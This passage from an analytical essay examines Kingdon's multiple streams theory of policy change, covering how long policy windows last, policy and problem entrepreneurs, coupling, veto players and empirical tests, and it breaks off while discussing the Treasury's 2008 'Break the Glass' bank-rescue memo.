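John Keeler's *Opening the Window for Reform* (1993) asks when democratic governments manage to pass unusually large reform programmes, and compares the effects of crises with those of election victories. After a big victory, leaders can claim a mandate, they have more votes in the legislature, and their supporters expect results. A crisis makes delay look dangerous, and a severe one may make leaders fear unrest. A crisis can also discredit the party in power and give its opponents a big victory, so crises lead to reform partly through the elections that follow them.

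The stock market crashed in October 1929, but the largest reforms of the Great Depression came after Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933 with big majorities in both houses of Congress. The crisis had helped elect him. Lyndon Johnson faced no comparable economic crisis when he began his full term in 1965, although the assassination of John Kennedy in 1963 had affected the public mood. Johnson had won 61 per cent of the vote, and his party held more than two-thirds of the seats in each house. Congress created Medicare and Medicaid in July 1965.

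These cases suggest that a mandate can produce major reform without an economic crisis, while a crisis may produce much less reform until someone has the votes to respond. But they are weak evidence, because both are famous for the reforms that followed. A fair comparison would also include landslides that led to little reform, and severe crises under governments without a majority. The size of a mandate is also partly a matter of interpretation, since voters may have been rejecting the loser more than endorsing the winner's plans.

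Keeler was also explaining large programmes covering many subjects, whereas Kingdon's windows usually concern one. A landslide helps proposals the new government already cares about, but other advocates may find it harder to get attention because ministers and committees are busy with its priorities.

### How long windows last

Kingdon wrote that "Windows do not stay open long", without giving a typical length. The cases above give some idea of the timing. Nixon endorsed prepaid health care a year after Ellwood's meeting with his officials. Johnson signed Medicare about nine months after his election, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* accident. But these are the times successful advocates needed, so they don't show how much longer each window would have stayed open, and they leave out every window that closed before advocates succeeded.

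Howlett's Canadian figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly attention fades. The correlation between one month's parliamentary mentions of a subject and the next month's ranged from 0.33 for nuclear issues to 0.51 for acid rain. If attention fades at a steady rate, half of any unusual rise would be gone within about a month. Random variation in monthly counts makes attention seem to fade faster than it does, so the true time is probably longer. The window can also stay open for a minister and a few officials who keep working on a bill long after Parliament has stopped talking about it.

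Political windows last roughly until the next election at most. Johnson's party, for example, lost 47 House seats in November 1966, two years after his landslide. Problem windows have no such limit, and some may stay open for a long time. In *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, Zahariadis drops the usual assumption that windows are brief and compares two problem windows to see whether policy can change while a window stays continuously open. Long openings would weaken Kingdon's argument for having a proposal ready in advance.

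Measuring how long a policy window stays open requires a start date and an end date, and researchers have no agreed way to set either. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) describe the link between crises and policy change as often invoked but still fragile, both in its concepts and in its testable hypotheses. They also observe that policymakers no longer see disruptions as rare external shocks, because economic, health, geopolitical and environmental crises have become more frequent. When one crisis begins before the last has ended, a researcher may be unable to tell when one window closed and the next opened.

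## How a waiting proposal is joined to a problem and enacted

When a window opens, somebody has to bring a proposal to the newly interested officials and persuade them that it addresses their problem. Kingdon found that policy entrepreneurs did most of this. He rated them very or somewhat important in 15 of his 23 case studies and unimportant in only three. They held various jobs in Congress, government agencies, lobbying and universities. Some hoped to protect a budget or advance a career, while others believed in the policy or liked being involved.

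Kingdon thought a successful entrepreneur needed a claim to be heard, which could come from expertise, holding office or speaking for an organised group. Political connections and negotiating skill also helped. Ellwood, for example, could get a meeting with senior health officials in 1970, and someone with an equally good idea but no contacts might have missed the window. But Kingdon thought persistence mattered most, because an advocate may have to give the same talk for years before officials have any use for it.

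Cairney (2017) combines many case studies into one account of effective entrepreneurs, who frame a problem, have a solution ready, and exploit policymakers' motive and opportunity to choose it. An advocate can work on the framing and the solution years ahead, but has to judge the motive and the opportunity at the time. Some entrepreneurs act because they believe they have to, rather than because they are looking for an opening. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe research by Petridou and colleagues that identified these "reactive" entrepreneurs in Swedish local emergency management.

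It is hard to tell how much difference policy entrepreneurs make, because equally persistent advocates of failed proposals are easy to overlook. Brookings includes entrepreneurs among the things that can open a window, but Herweg and colleagues do not. If entrepreneurs can open windows, a researcher who treats the window and the entrepreneur as separate conditions may be counting the same thing twice.

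### Defining the problem first

Someone else may have shaped how officials understand a problem before a policy entrepreneur arrives with a proposal. Knaggård (2015), in *The Multiple Streams Framework and the Problem Broker*, calls this person a problem broker. The broker presents a condition as something the government must deal with and tries to persuade policymakers to see it that way. A broker argues that something has to be done, while a policy entrepreneur argues for a particular policy. One person can do both, but scientists in particular often stop at describing the problem.

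Knaggård's main example is Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist. In 1975 he tried to interest Swedish policymakers in climate change, with little success, and he kept trying through the 1980s. He was an expert adviser at the centre of the Swedish government from 1986 to 1991, and became the first chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988 to assess the research. Bolin believed that scientists should inform politicians without recommending policies, and the panel adopted the same rule. Others in Sweden were also persistent in arguing that climate change had natural causes, but they had less access and credibility than Bolin, and policymakers paid them little attention.

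Knaggård says Bolin's presence was the main reason his opponents' argument failed. The evidence for human-caused warming was also growing stronger in those years, which would have helped anyone making Bolin's case. But his opponents got more of a hearing in other countries, where policymakers had the same research, so the evidence can't be the whole explanation. Knaggård herself says her account still lacks the empirical base it needs.

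Once policymakers accept a description of a problem, only some proposals make sense to them. A carbon tax is a reasonable response if they think emissions are warming the planet, whereas policymakers who think the causes are natural may build sea walls but have no reason to tax fuel. Supporters of Sweden's carbon tax, introduced in 1991, therefore needed policymakers to accept Bolin's description, even though he had deliberately avoided recommending policies.

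Knaggård argues that a convincing description of a problem combines knowledge with values and emotions, in proportions that depend on the audience. Specialised civil servants can use technical detail, while politicians and the public respond more to what is at stake and how urgent it seems. She also advises brokers to start long before a decision is due, because policymakers seldom replace a description they have already accepted.

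### One proposal, several problems

Advocates can also keep the same proposal and change the problem they say it solves. Kingdon's example was federal funding for urban mass transit, which includes city buses, subways and commuter trains. Supporters first argued mainly that transit would relieve traffic congestion. When interest in congestion faded and the environmental movement grew, they argued that it would reduce air pollution. When energy became the prominent problem, they argued that it would save fuel.

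Congress acted in all three periods. It created a grant programme for transit equipment and construction in 1964 and greatly enlarged it in 1970. In 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo began, it also agreed to help pay transit systems' running costs.

The dates fit Kingdon's account, but transit systems were also losing passengers and money throughout the period, and mayors and transit unions would have wanted federal help whichever problem was fashionable. The proposal also changed, since the 1964 programme did not cover running costs. All three arguments depended on the claim that better transit would get people out of their cars, so anyone who doubted that claim had reason to doubt all three.

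In *Surfing for Problems* (2009), Jessica Boscarino found that environmental groups working on American forestry policy linked the policies they favoured to different problems as attention shifted, a practice she called "problem surfing". Her finding supports Kingdon's description of how advocates behave. It is weaker evidence that the tactic works, because groups may switch problems and still lose.

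A proposal attached to a new problem has to compete with other solutions to that problem. As an energy policy, mass transit had to compete with fuel-economy standards for cars, which Congress passed in 1975. Renewable energy can face similar competition. In 2007 European leaders set separate 2020 targets for emissions and renewable energy, but their 2030 targets, agreed in 2014, did less to favor particular technologies. *Wipeout?* uses the ideas of problem surfing and spillover to examine why so few groups pressed hard to keep several targets. A politician who worries about dependence on imported gas may well want a renewables target, while one who worries only about emissions may prefer to let companies find the cheapest way to cut them.

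### Starting from the problem or the solution

Zahariadis distinguished two kinds of coupling by what politicians start with. In consequential coupling, they have a problem and look for a solution. In doctrinal coupling, they are already committed to a solution, usually for ideological reasons, and look for a problem that justifies it. He expected consequential coupling when a window opens in the problem stream and doctrinal coupling when one opens in the politics stream.

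George W. Bush's tax cut is an example of doctrinal coupling. Bush proposed it in December 1999, while running for president, and argued that the government would have a surplus and should return the money to taxpayers. By early 2001 the economy was slowing, and he presented much the same plan as a way to revive it. His commitment to lower taxes did not depend on either argument.

After a disaster, an advocate has to convince officials that the proposal would have prevented the harm or would prevent similar harm in future. After an election, the advocate has to make the proposal appeal to what the winners already believe, and supporters can settle later which problem it solves.

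Bandau (2021), in *Squaring the Circle*, adds electoral coupling, in which politicians take up a proposal to win votes. He argues that conviction and electoral motives can override technical and legal doubts. For example, in Germany's 2013 election campaign, the Christian Social Union, a Bavarian party in the governing coalition, promised a motorway toll that would charge foreign drivers without making German drivers pay more. Critics warned that this would violate European Union rules against discrimination. Parliament passed the toll in 2015 anyway, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2019. The government later agreed to pay €243 million in compensation to the companies it had hired to run the toll. The proposal should have failed Kingdon's criteria for survival, so those criteria evidently matter less when a party badly wants a policy.

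### Competing explanations of a crisis

When a crisis begins, people rarely agree on its cause. In spring 2020, COVID-19 spread through several German abattoirs, and in June more than 1,500 workers at one Tönnies plant in Rheda-Wiedenbrück tested positive. Subcontractors employed many of the workers, most of them from eastern Europe, and often housed them in crowded flats. The food workers' union had called for an end to subcontracting for years and now blamed the practice for the outbreaks. A company representative suggested that workers had brought the virus back from visits home. An investigation of the first cases at the plant pointed to the cold, recirculated air in the cutting room.

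*Relational coupling of multiple streams* (2022) uses the abattoir infections to study coupling through what people say. It builds on Blum, who looks at the statements in which entrepreneurs connect elements of the streams, and on Dolan, who shows that people may join only some of the streams. Studying statements makes coupling easier to observe, because a researcher can record, for example, when union officials first blamed infections on subcontracting and whether ministers later repeated the argument.

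The union described the problem, supplied a solution and put pressure on politicians. Kingdon placed interest groups mainly in the politics stream, but *Interest groups in multiple streams* uses German labour market policy and European chemicals regulation to argue that they can be active in all three. Hubertus Heil, the Social Democratic labour minister, took up the union's demand in May 2020, and parliament banned subcontracting in the core work of large meat companies that December. The ban might improve housing and make it easier to hold employers responsible, but it would not change the air in a cutting room. The union's proposal was adopted even though its explanation did not fully account for how the virus spread.

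Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell call the deliberate use of such moments "crisis exploitation". *Crisis Exploitation* (2009) draws on 15 cases in which politicians and their critics fought over how serious a crisis was, who was responsible and what should change. Critics tended to present the crisis as a symptom of bad policy, while those in charge had reason to call it an isolated accident or blame something outside their control.

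They separate the contest over office-holders from the contest over policies, because either can change without the other. A minister may resign and leave the policy untouched, or a leader may stay in power by adopting the critics' proposal. When terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, three days before an election, the Spanish government blamed the Basque group ETA. Evidence soon pointed to Islamist militants, and the governing party lost. The argument was mostly about the government's honesty, which helped the opposition but did little for anyone with a proposal on railway security.

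Boin and his colleagues present their conclusions as suggestions for further research, and their 15 cases, all well-known crises, can't show how often advocates succeed. But by their account, a proposal is useful after a crisis only if officials accept an explanation of the crisis that the proposal fits. Prepared advocates may neglect this condition, and opponents will have their own explanation ready.

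### When nobody has a workable proposal

Sometimes an event is so new that specialists have no proposal to offer. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) argues that governments may still act, which the standard version of the framework does not explain. Kingdon had in mind officials with too much information, who must choose among competing interpretations and solutions. The paper calls this interpretative ambiguity and contrasts it with epistemic ambiguity, where officials know too little even to tell which information they need.

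They ask the reader to imagine a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows why it has risen, whether it will stay high or which districts are in danger, so the city can't sensibly compare sea walls with limits on building. Once officials have measurements, they can compare the options and work out a proposal. But developers and residents can then dispute the measurements and what follows from them, so more knowledge often makes the argument more heated.

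While knowledge is scarce, specialists can't properly assess whether a proposal is feasible or what it will cost, so Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect policy entrepreneurs to rely more on values and likely public support. Politicians may then adopt an "ad-hoc solution", a temporary measure based on a rule of thumb. They might follow the precautionary principle and restrict something until good evidence shows it is safe, or choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They might also copy another country or make a mainly symbolic gesture.

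Politicians often prefer to wait when a problem is poorly understood, because acting can go badly wrong. Hemesath and Wenzelburger think politicians are more likely to act if a focusing event has alarmed people and trusted experts can't reassure them, or if a problem broker persuades the public that the uncertainty is itself dangerous. An entrepreneur dealing with such a problem depends heavily on an expert's reputation, and will lose support if the expert turns out to be wrong.

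The article is theoretical and uses brief examples rather than a case study, including the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, rules on nanotechnology and the European moratorium on genetically modified organisms. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, although there was little evidence of harm. It had required approval for such crops since 1990, so governments could block new ones by withholding approval. Precaution was also already a familiar principle in European environmental policy. Nobody had a proposal suited to the limited new evidence, but officials had a general tool they knew how to use.

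Hemesath and Wenzelburger partly accept this, since they expect officials to borrow from other fields. Their argument therefore departs less from Kingdon than it first seems. Governments can act without a detailed proposal, but they still tend to use something that already exists. Hemesath and Wenzelburger also mention European defence after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where various plans had existed for some time but became affordable or practical only in the new circumstances.

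Hemesath and Wenzelburger revise one of the framework's hypotheses to say that a proposal that fails the criteria for survival is much less likely to reach the agenda, unless it offers an ad-hoc solution under epistemic ambiguity. This exception could make the theory harder to refute, because a researcher could explain any unready proposal's success by saying that uncertainty was high. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the uncertainty independently. Hemesath and Wenzelburger suggest using disagreement among experts, missing data and the newness of the subject.

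### The second coupling

A proposal on the agenda still needs votes, and later scholars disagree about how to fit this stage into Kingdon's framework. In *Moving Policy Theory Forward* (2016), Howlett, McConnell and Perl argue that three streams aren't enough for the later stages, where programme administrators and others become important, and propose five. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer kept the three streams and added a second coupling, in which a leader looks for a majority.

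They call this leader a political entrepreneur. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg explain that this may be a minister or a member of parliament who did not help develop the idea but was persuaded by a policy entrepreneur. A policy entrepreneur has to know the proposal well and convince a few important people, while a political entrepreneur has to know what each undecided legislator wants.

Political entrepreneurs win votes through concessions, package deals and manipulation. A concession changes the proposal to satisfy someone who objects to part of it. A package deal adds something else that the person wants, which may have nothing to do with the original problem. In 2008, for example, the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue, then passed it four days later with unrelated tax breaks attached. Manipulation can mean presenting information selectively or changing what a vote appears to be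 about.

Gerhard Schröder used all three to pass the German labour reforms. Peter Hartz's commission had reported in August 2002, and Schröder had promised to carry out its proposals in full. The most disputed part, later known as Hartz IV, merged long-term unemployment assistance with the less generous social assistance. Many Social Democrats disliked it. In 2003 Schröder threatened to resign if his party did not support his wider reform programme, which turned the dispute about benefits into a vote on his leadership.

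Schröder also made concessions. Left-wing members of his party won a rule that unemployed people would only have to accept jobs paying the usual local wage, and the lower house passed the bill in October. But the bill needed the consent of the upper house, where state governments led by the opposition Christian Democrats had a majority. In December the two sides negotiated a package that covered the labour reforms and the timing of income tax cuts, and the Christian Democrats got the local-wage rule removed.

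The two sides also disagreed about whether the federal employment agency or local authorities should look after the long-term unemployed. They settled on joint offices in most places, and allowed 69 local authorities to do the job alone. In 2007 the Constitutional Court ruled that the joint offices violated the constitution, and parliament amended the constitution in 2010 to keep them. A specialist designing the system from scratch is unlikely to have chosen this arrangement, but it was needed to win a majority.

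Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point out that such bargaining leaves laws ambiguous, because each side may have voted for its own reading of the text. The people who carry out the law must then decide what it means, so advocates who stop paying attention once a bill passes may lose much of what they gained.

### Who can block a proposal

The concessions a political entrepreneur has to make depend largely on the number of veto players, the people or bodies who must agree to a change in the law. Each may want a different concession, and a change that satisfies one may lose another's support. More veto players therefore usually make a proposal less likely to pass and more likely to be altered along the way. They also make the law harder to repeal once it has passed.

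Veto players affect the earlier stages too. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, draw on case studies from many countries to show how rules influence each part of the framework. They expect the government to have the advantage in defining problems where power is concentrated and there are few points at which a law can be blocked, but expect small groups to be able to compete with it where power is divided. Habits and past policies also matter. For example, officials in a country with a limited welfare state may welcome global competition that Scandinavian officials see as a threat.

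Ellen Immergut compared the politics of health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland. Doctors in all three countries opposed government plans that threatened their independence. In Switzerland, opponents of a law can force a referendum by collecting enough signatures, and doctors and their allies used this to defeat or weaken national health insurance. Swedish governments could usually rely on a majority in parliament, so Swedish doctors had nowhere else to take their objections. The comparison suggests that the doctors' influence depended more on the rules about who could stop a law than on their numbers or arguments.

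In parliamentary systems, political parties also fill many of the roles Kingdon gave to others. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg argue that parties matter more there than the national mood or interest groups, and that their policy experts can be important members of the policy community. An American advocate can look for a sponsor among 535 members of Congress, many of whom will introduce a bill without their leaders' approval. An advocate in Britain or Germany usually has to persuade a party, preferably before it writes its manifesto or negotiates a coalition agreement.

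A party with a secure majority can then pass even a difficult proposal quickly. The British Conservatives promised to privatise the railways in their 1992 manifesto, won the election that April and passed the law in November 1993, although questions about how a divided railway would work were still unsettled. A coalition lets each partner bargain. When Germany banned subcontracting in the meat industry, the Christian Democrats, who governed with Heil's party, won a three-year exception that let meat processors keep some agency workers under strict conditions.

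Congressional procedure can change a law in ways that have little to do with its purpose. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition. Bills passed through a special budget procedure need only a simple majority, but its rules make it very hard to pass measures that would increase the deficit beyond the years the budget plan covers. Bush's allies used this procedure to pass his 2001 tax cut. He had asked for about $1.6 trillion over ten years, and moderate senators forced him to accept $1.35 trillion. To comply with the deficit rule, Congress also set the whole tax cut to expire at the end of 2010. Nobody had campaigned for a temporary tax cut, and its supporters had to go back to Congress to extend it in 2010 and make most of it permanent in January 2013.

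## How well the theory has stood up to testing

Researchers have applied Kingdon's framework to subjects as different as German labour reform and the International Olympic Committee, but few have tested its claims. Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 311 applications published in English-language journals between 2000 and 2013 in *A River Runs Through It* (2016). DeLeo and colleagues repeated the search for 2014 to 2022 and found another 334, for a total of 645. The number published each year rose from 19 in 2014 to 59 in 2022.

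The total is approximate, because the two reviews used slightly different rules for what counts as an application. DeLeo and colleagues started with 3,459 articles that cited Kingdon's book or one of the handbook chapters on the framework. They kept the 334 whose abstracts stated that they applied, tested or examined it. Of these, 73 combined the framework with another theory of policymaking. Ninety-four dealt with health, 84 with governance and only 12 with technology.

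This growth shows that researchers find Kingdon's terms useful, but not that he was right. Jones and colleagues found that studies often used the main terms, such as streams and windows, but were much less likely to use the parts of each stream, such as indicators. They also found, in a passage DeLeo and colleagues quote, that researchers with the same vocabulary "do not all share the same definition of concepts". DeLeo and colleagues did not repeat the count of studies using each concept, so their figures can't show whether later work was more thorough.

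Cairney and Jones combined a close reading of representative studies with a wider survey of articles that drew on Kingdon. They found that most case studies used his terms to organise the story of one policy, and did little to refine the theory or connect it with other research on policymaking. Readers may learn a good deal about individual policies from such studies, but even a hundred of them wouldn't test the theory, because each author decides separately what counts as an open window or a ready proposal.

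### Are the streams independent?

DeLeo and colleagues write that, of the six assumptions Kingdon's framework takes from the garbage can model, the independence of the streams tends to get the most attention from scholars. Critics including Mucciaroni think the streams affect one another. For example, a new government may regard different conditions as problems, and specialists who expect a friendlier minister after the next election may revive a plan they had put aside.

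In *Participation in Policy Streams* (2010), Scott Robinson and Warren Eller tested the assumption that problems and solutions run in separate streams, using a survey of Texas school districts about their policies on school violence. They reasoned that if the streams were separate, different people should be active in each. Knowing that parents, say, had helped to identify violence as a problem should then reveal little about whether parents had helped to work out what to do. They found instead that people who took part in one stream tended to take part in the other.

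The result counts against the idea that each stream has its own participants, but it is weaker evidence about whether problems and solutions develop separately. In a small district, the superintendent and a few principals handle almost everything, so they would appear in both streams even if one of them had been recommending metal detectors for years before anybody worried about violence. To test whether the two develop separately, a researcher would have to find out when each solution first circulated and when people began to see a problem. A national government, with its thousands of specialists, also has far more room for a division of labour than a school district.

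Defenders of the framework, including Zahariadis, treat the streams' independence as a working assumption. They accept that the streams influence one another, but treat their development as separate in order to notice when someone connects them. A researcher who assumed that solutions are responses to problems might never look for the person who attached an old solution to a new problem. This reply makes the assumption easier to defend but harder to test, since almost any amount of influence between the streams seems compatible with it.

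Advocates who prepare proposals need only that a proposal can exist before officials want it, as prepaid health care and many other examples show. This doesn't require the streams to be fully independent. But connections between the streams make the value of preparation harder to measure. Specialists who follow politics will tend to draft what they expect the next government to accept. A ready proposal will then often accompany success even if preparation made no difference, because the specialists chose a subject on which action was already likely.

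### Could the theory be wrong?

Critics also object that the framework explains events only after they have happened, since a researcher who knows that a bill failed can decide that the window was never open. If the framework can fit success and failure equally well, it doesn't explain why a bill passes or fails.

Supporters have replied by committing themselves to hypotheses. DeLeo and colleagues describe an international network of scholars who share a set of hypotheses and want to test them systematically in different kinds of political system. One hypothesis, that proposals meeting the criteria for survival are more likely to reach the agenda, could quite easily fail. A researcher could take twenty proposals that specialists were discussing when a new parliament met, rate each against the criteria, publish the ratings and wait two years. If low-rated proposals reached the agenda as often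 as high-rated ones, it would be hard to maintain that the criteria matter.

Researchers have mostly tested the theory against records of policies whose outcomes they already knew. Such a test can still be sound if they give the documents from before the policy window opened to a colleague who doesn't know the outcome. This is difficult with famous cases, because anyone who studies American politics knows that Medicare passed.

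Even with good hypotheses, the framework makes modest predictions. It can't predict when an oil tanker will run aground, and Howlett's Canadian study found only modest links between scheduled events and what Parliament discussed. But the framework can predict what is more likely to happen if a window opens, which is mostly what advocates need to know when deciding whether to draft a proposal now.

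### Turning metaphors into measurements

Streams and windows are metaphors, and even the work of a single scholar, Rob DeLeo, differs on whether a window opens before or after the streams are joined. *Data Matters…Sometimes* (2017), a summary of research by DeLeo in Policy & Politics, puts the joining first, while the guide he later wrote with Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis has the window open first. Researchers who followed different versions would record different windows in the same case.

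Cairney and Zahariadis see the theory's flexible metaphor as an opportunity because researchers can turn it into something measurable in whatever setting they study. Herweg and colleagues attempted this by proposing a rule for deciding when the policy stream is ready. DeLeo and colleagues wrote their guide partly because advice on how to do this was scattered across edited volumes and journal articles, which they thought encouraged scholars to talk past one another.

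Precise rules for identifying political windows can misclassify cases. If a researcher defines a window as the six months after an election, everyone can agree on the dates, but the rule will count elections after which nobody in government wanted anything new and miss ministers who change their minds in the third year. A looser definition avoids these errors but brings back disagreement about what counts as a window. Researchers can at least report whether their conclusions hold when the definition changes, for example from six months to twelve.

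### Windows that led nowhere

Many studies of the framework begin with a policy that changed, which can mislead even a careful researcher. Suppose ten of 40 policy windows ended in a new law. A researcher who studies only those ten finds that eight had a ready proposal behind them. This looks like strong support for preparing in advance, but the researcher hasn't checked how many of the other 30 windows also had a ready proposal.

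Suppose 40 windows opened and ten produced a law, eight of them with a proposal ready in advance. If advocates had a ready proposal in 20 of the 40 windows, the success rate was 40 per cent with one (8 of 20) and 10 per cent without (2 of 20), and preparation looks very valuable. If they had one in 32 windows, the rate was 25 per cent both with one (8 of 32) and without (2 of 8), and preparation made no difference. The ten laws look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to study the 30 windows that produced no law to tell the cases apart.

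On a strict reading of Kingdon, no proposal reaches the agenda unless it is ready. Studies of successes can still refute this by finding a proposal that reached the agenda before it was ready, and the German motorway toll comes close to being such a case. The toll is consistent with the weaker claim that a ready proposal has a better chance, but testing that claim requires studying proposals that failed as well.

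Kingdon included some failures among his 23 case studies. A researcher can go further by choosing the windows first, perhaps every change of health minister in ten countries over twenty years, and tracking what came of each. This is laborious because, while laws leave a public record, a proposal that nobody took up may survive only as a consultant's report or a bill that never had a hearing. If the researcher misses these, windows that produced no law will seem to have had no ready proposals, and preparation will look more useful than it was.

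### Twenty-four Oxfam campaigns

Most of the applications that Jones and colleagues reviewed concerned North America (34 per cent) or Europe (43 per cent), and most examined a single case. Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts* (2021), compared 24 cases in which the charity Oxfam and its local partners had tried to influence policy, in 20 countries on four continents. They used independent evaluations of projects that Oxfam had selected at random, so campaigns were included whether or not they had succeeded. Eight of the 15 attempts to change a policy succeeded, as did 15 of the 22 attempts to expand civic space, meaning the opportunities that citizens and their organisations have to influence policy.

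The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with a particular result. They scored each campaign on five conditions:

- whether Oxfam itself played a prominent part;
- whether the campaigners used a policy window;
- whether they targeted more than one level of government;
- whether they worked cooperatively with officials or politicians (an insider strategy);
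- whether they put public pressure on them (an outsider strategy).

Most of the scores could be 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. Campaigners scored 1 if they took strategic advantage of a window, 0.75 if they used one less strategically, 0.25 if a window was open but they did not use it, and 0 if there was no evidence of a window. The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that reliably accompanied success. Unlike an ordinary regression, which estimates each condition's separate effect, this method allows a condition to matter only alongside others, and allows several routes to the same result. It therefore suits a theory in which the streams have to come together.

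Every campaign that changed policy made some use of an insider strategy, but an insider strategy was not enough by itself. Two combinations of factors were associated with success, and in both, local organisations took the lead while Oxfam stayed in the background. In one, the local organisations worked with insiders, used a policy window and targeted several levels of government. Fundación Jubileo did this in Bolivia, where it promoted a law on social auditing in La Paz. It had the opening created by the new national constitution of 2009, and personal contacts that included the city's archbishop. In the other, local groups worked with insiders while applying public pressure. Women's organisations led both campaigns of this type, one in England and one in Bolivia, and both campaigns dealt with gender policy.

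Campaigns that fitted either combination almost always succeeded, with a consistency score of 0.95 out of 1. But the two combinations had a coverage of only 0.56, so they accounted for a little over half of the success in the sample, and each was based on two campaigns. Five conditions that can each be present or absent produce 32 possible combinations, far more than 15 campaigns could cover. Reclassifying one campaign might therefore change the result.

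The study doesn't isolate the effect of having a proposal ready, because readiness was not one of its five conditions. A campaign could get the top score for using a window whether its supporters had drafted their proposal five years earlier or the week before. The scoring also puts campaigns that missed a window on the same side of the dividing line as campaigns that never had one. The lack of a ready proposal ought to do the most damage in campaigns that missed a window, so a test of preparation would have to examine those campaigns separately.

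Shephard and colleagues say that they aimed to refine the framework's concepts, not to test it as a whole. They also say that their method handles the order of events poorly. This is a serious limit here because the value of a ready proposal depends on its existing before the window opens. After scoring so many campaigns, they suggest that using the framework's metaphors as a common language for comparing cases may be more helpful than turning every part of it into a measurement. That may be right for researchers comparing campaigns in Afghanistan and Bolivia, but it leaves the objection about measurement mostly unanswered.

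*Mixing and matching* (Soni and Mistur, 2025), a more recent study of the United States, uses the same method to examine how governments below the federal level come to adopt a mix of electric vehicle policies. It looks at how elements within a single stream depend on one another. For instance, a rebate for buying an electric car is more attractive where drivers can find somewhere to charge it, so whether the rebate is workable may depend on what else the government is doing. This complicates the usual advice to get a proposal ready, since its readiness can change when a related policy passes or fails. But the study does not compare governments that had a proposal waiting with similar governments that had none.

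### Do indicators move the agenda?

*Data Matters…Sometimes*, a 2017 summary from *Policy & Politics*, observed that most research on indicators and official agendas had been qualitative, which makes it hard to say how often officials pay more attention after a figure worsens. DeLeo's answer, in brief, was that data sometimes matter. DeLeo and Alex Duarte returned to the relationship between indicators and agenda-setting in *Does Data Drive Policymaking?* (2022), which DeLeo and colleagues count among the systematic tests of the framework.

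Indicators are easy to test because someone else has already collected the data. A researcher can compare, say, yearly road deaths with the number of legislative hearings on road safety, and see whether hearings increase after deaths do. The data also include years when deaths rose but nobody held a hearing, so this design avoids studying only successes. One difficulty is that attention can change the indicator, as when a scandal leads hospitals to report infections they would previously have ignored. Another is that officials may react more to a journalist's account of the figures than to the figures themselves.

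A link between indicators and attention is evidence about the problem stream, but it does not by itself show whether having a proposal ready matters. The same rise in road deaths might lead to a new law in a state with a tested plan and only to a few speeches in a state without one. To test this, a researcher would need to record, for each rise, whether a proposal that met the criteria for survival was available at the time. That record might also help explain why data only sometimes attracts attention. If officials prefer problems they can do something about, as Cairney and Zahariadis suggest, a worsening figure should attract more attention where a solution already exists.

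### A building code for every Indian state

India's Energy Conservation Building Code sets minimum energy-efficiency standards for large commercial buildings. The national government introduced it in 2007 but left states to adapt it and make it compulsory, and it spread slowly. Goyal (2021), in *Policy Diffusion Through Multiple Streams*, tried to explain why only some states adopted it. He combined a close study of one state with a statistical comparison of many.

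Goyal's close study of Andhra Pradesh, in south-eastern India, used process tracing. He reconstructed the sequence of events from interviews, news reports and official documents to see whether each step led to the next as the theory predicts. In his account, a policy entrepreneur used outside influence and the example of earlier adoption elsewhere to exploit a policy window, and joined the three streams within the state. An official who has to approve a new rule can learn some things about its feasibility from another state's experience that are impossible to learn from a draft.

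Goyal used dyadic event history analysis for the wider comparison, which covered 2012 to 2018. This method takes pairs of states, one that might adopt a policy and one whose example it might follow, and tracks them over time to see which circumstances make adoption more likely. Goyal found that the effect of conditions in one stream on the spread of the code depended on conditions in the others. This is closer to what Kingdon claimed than separate effects for each stream would have been.

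Comparing states in pairs can make a small amount of evidence look large. India had 29 states for most of the period, which gives 812 ordered pairs (29 × 28), but each state can adopt the code for the first time only once. Many of the pairs therefore repeat information about the same few decisions, and a researcher has to allow for this when judging how certain the results are. Including states that did not adopt the code is still a great advantage, because most studies of the framework lack cases of failure.

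Goyal's study comes closer than the others to testing the effect of preparation, but it doesn't isolate that effect either. Every state could start from the same national code and only some adopted it, so having a drafted text was plainly not enough to secure adoption and can't explain why the states differed. The code's readiness could still vary between states, since a state needs engineers who can check building plans and developers who will accept the extra cost. But because every state in the comparison had a national code to copy, the study can't show how much the code itself helped. That would require knowing what the same states would have done about wasteful buildings if they had been forced to write their own rules from the beginning.

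## What happened to proposals drafted in advance

Writers who urge advocates to prepare often cite the American bank rescue of 2008. The Treasury wrote a rescue plan months ahead, and five months after writing it, drafted a separate three-page bill for Congress. The measure that officials used in October was only one of four options in the plan, and it is doubtful that the bill would have allowed it. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, treats the two documents as one, writing that the rescue's terms came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

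### The bank rescue of 2008

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Treasury officials began planning for something worse. Two of them, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo known as "Break the Glass". Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took both men to see Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. According to Swagel (2009), the memo went through more than a dozen versions. It proposed a $500 billion fund and four options: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee.

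The Treasury did not ask Congress for any of this in the spring. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would give a Treasury secretary such a fund. Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked for the Treasury at the time, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that officials feared a refusal might itself set off a collapse. Paulson says in the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History* that Lehman Brothers' failure on 15 September "catalyzed the political system".

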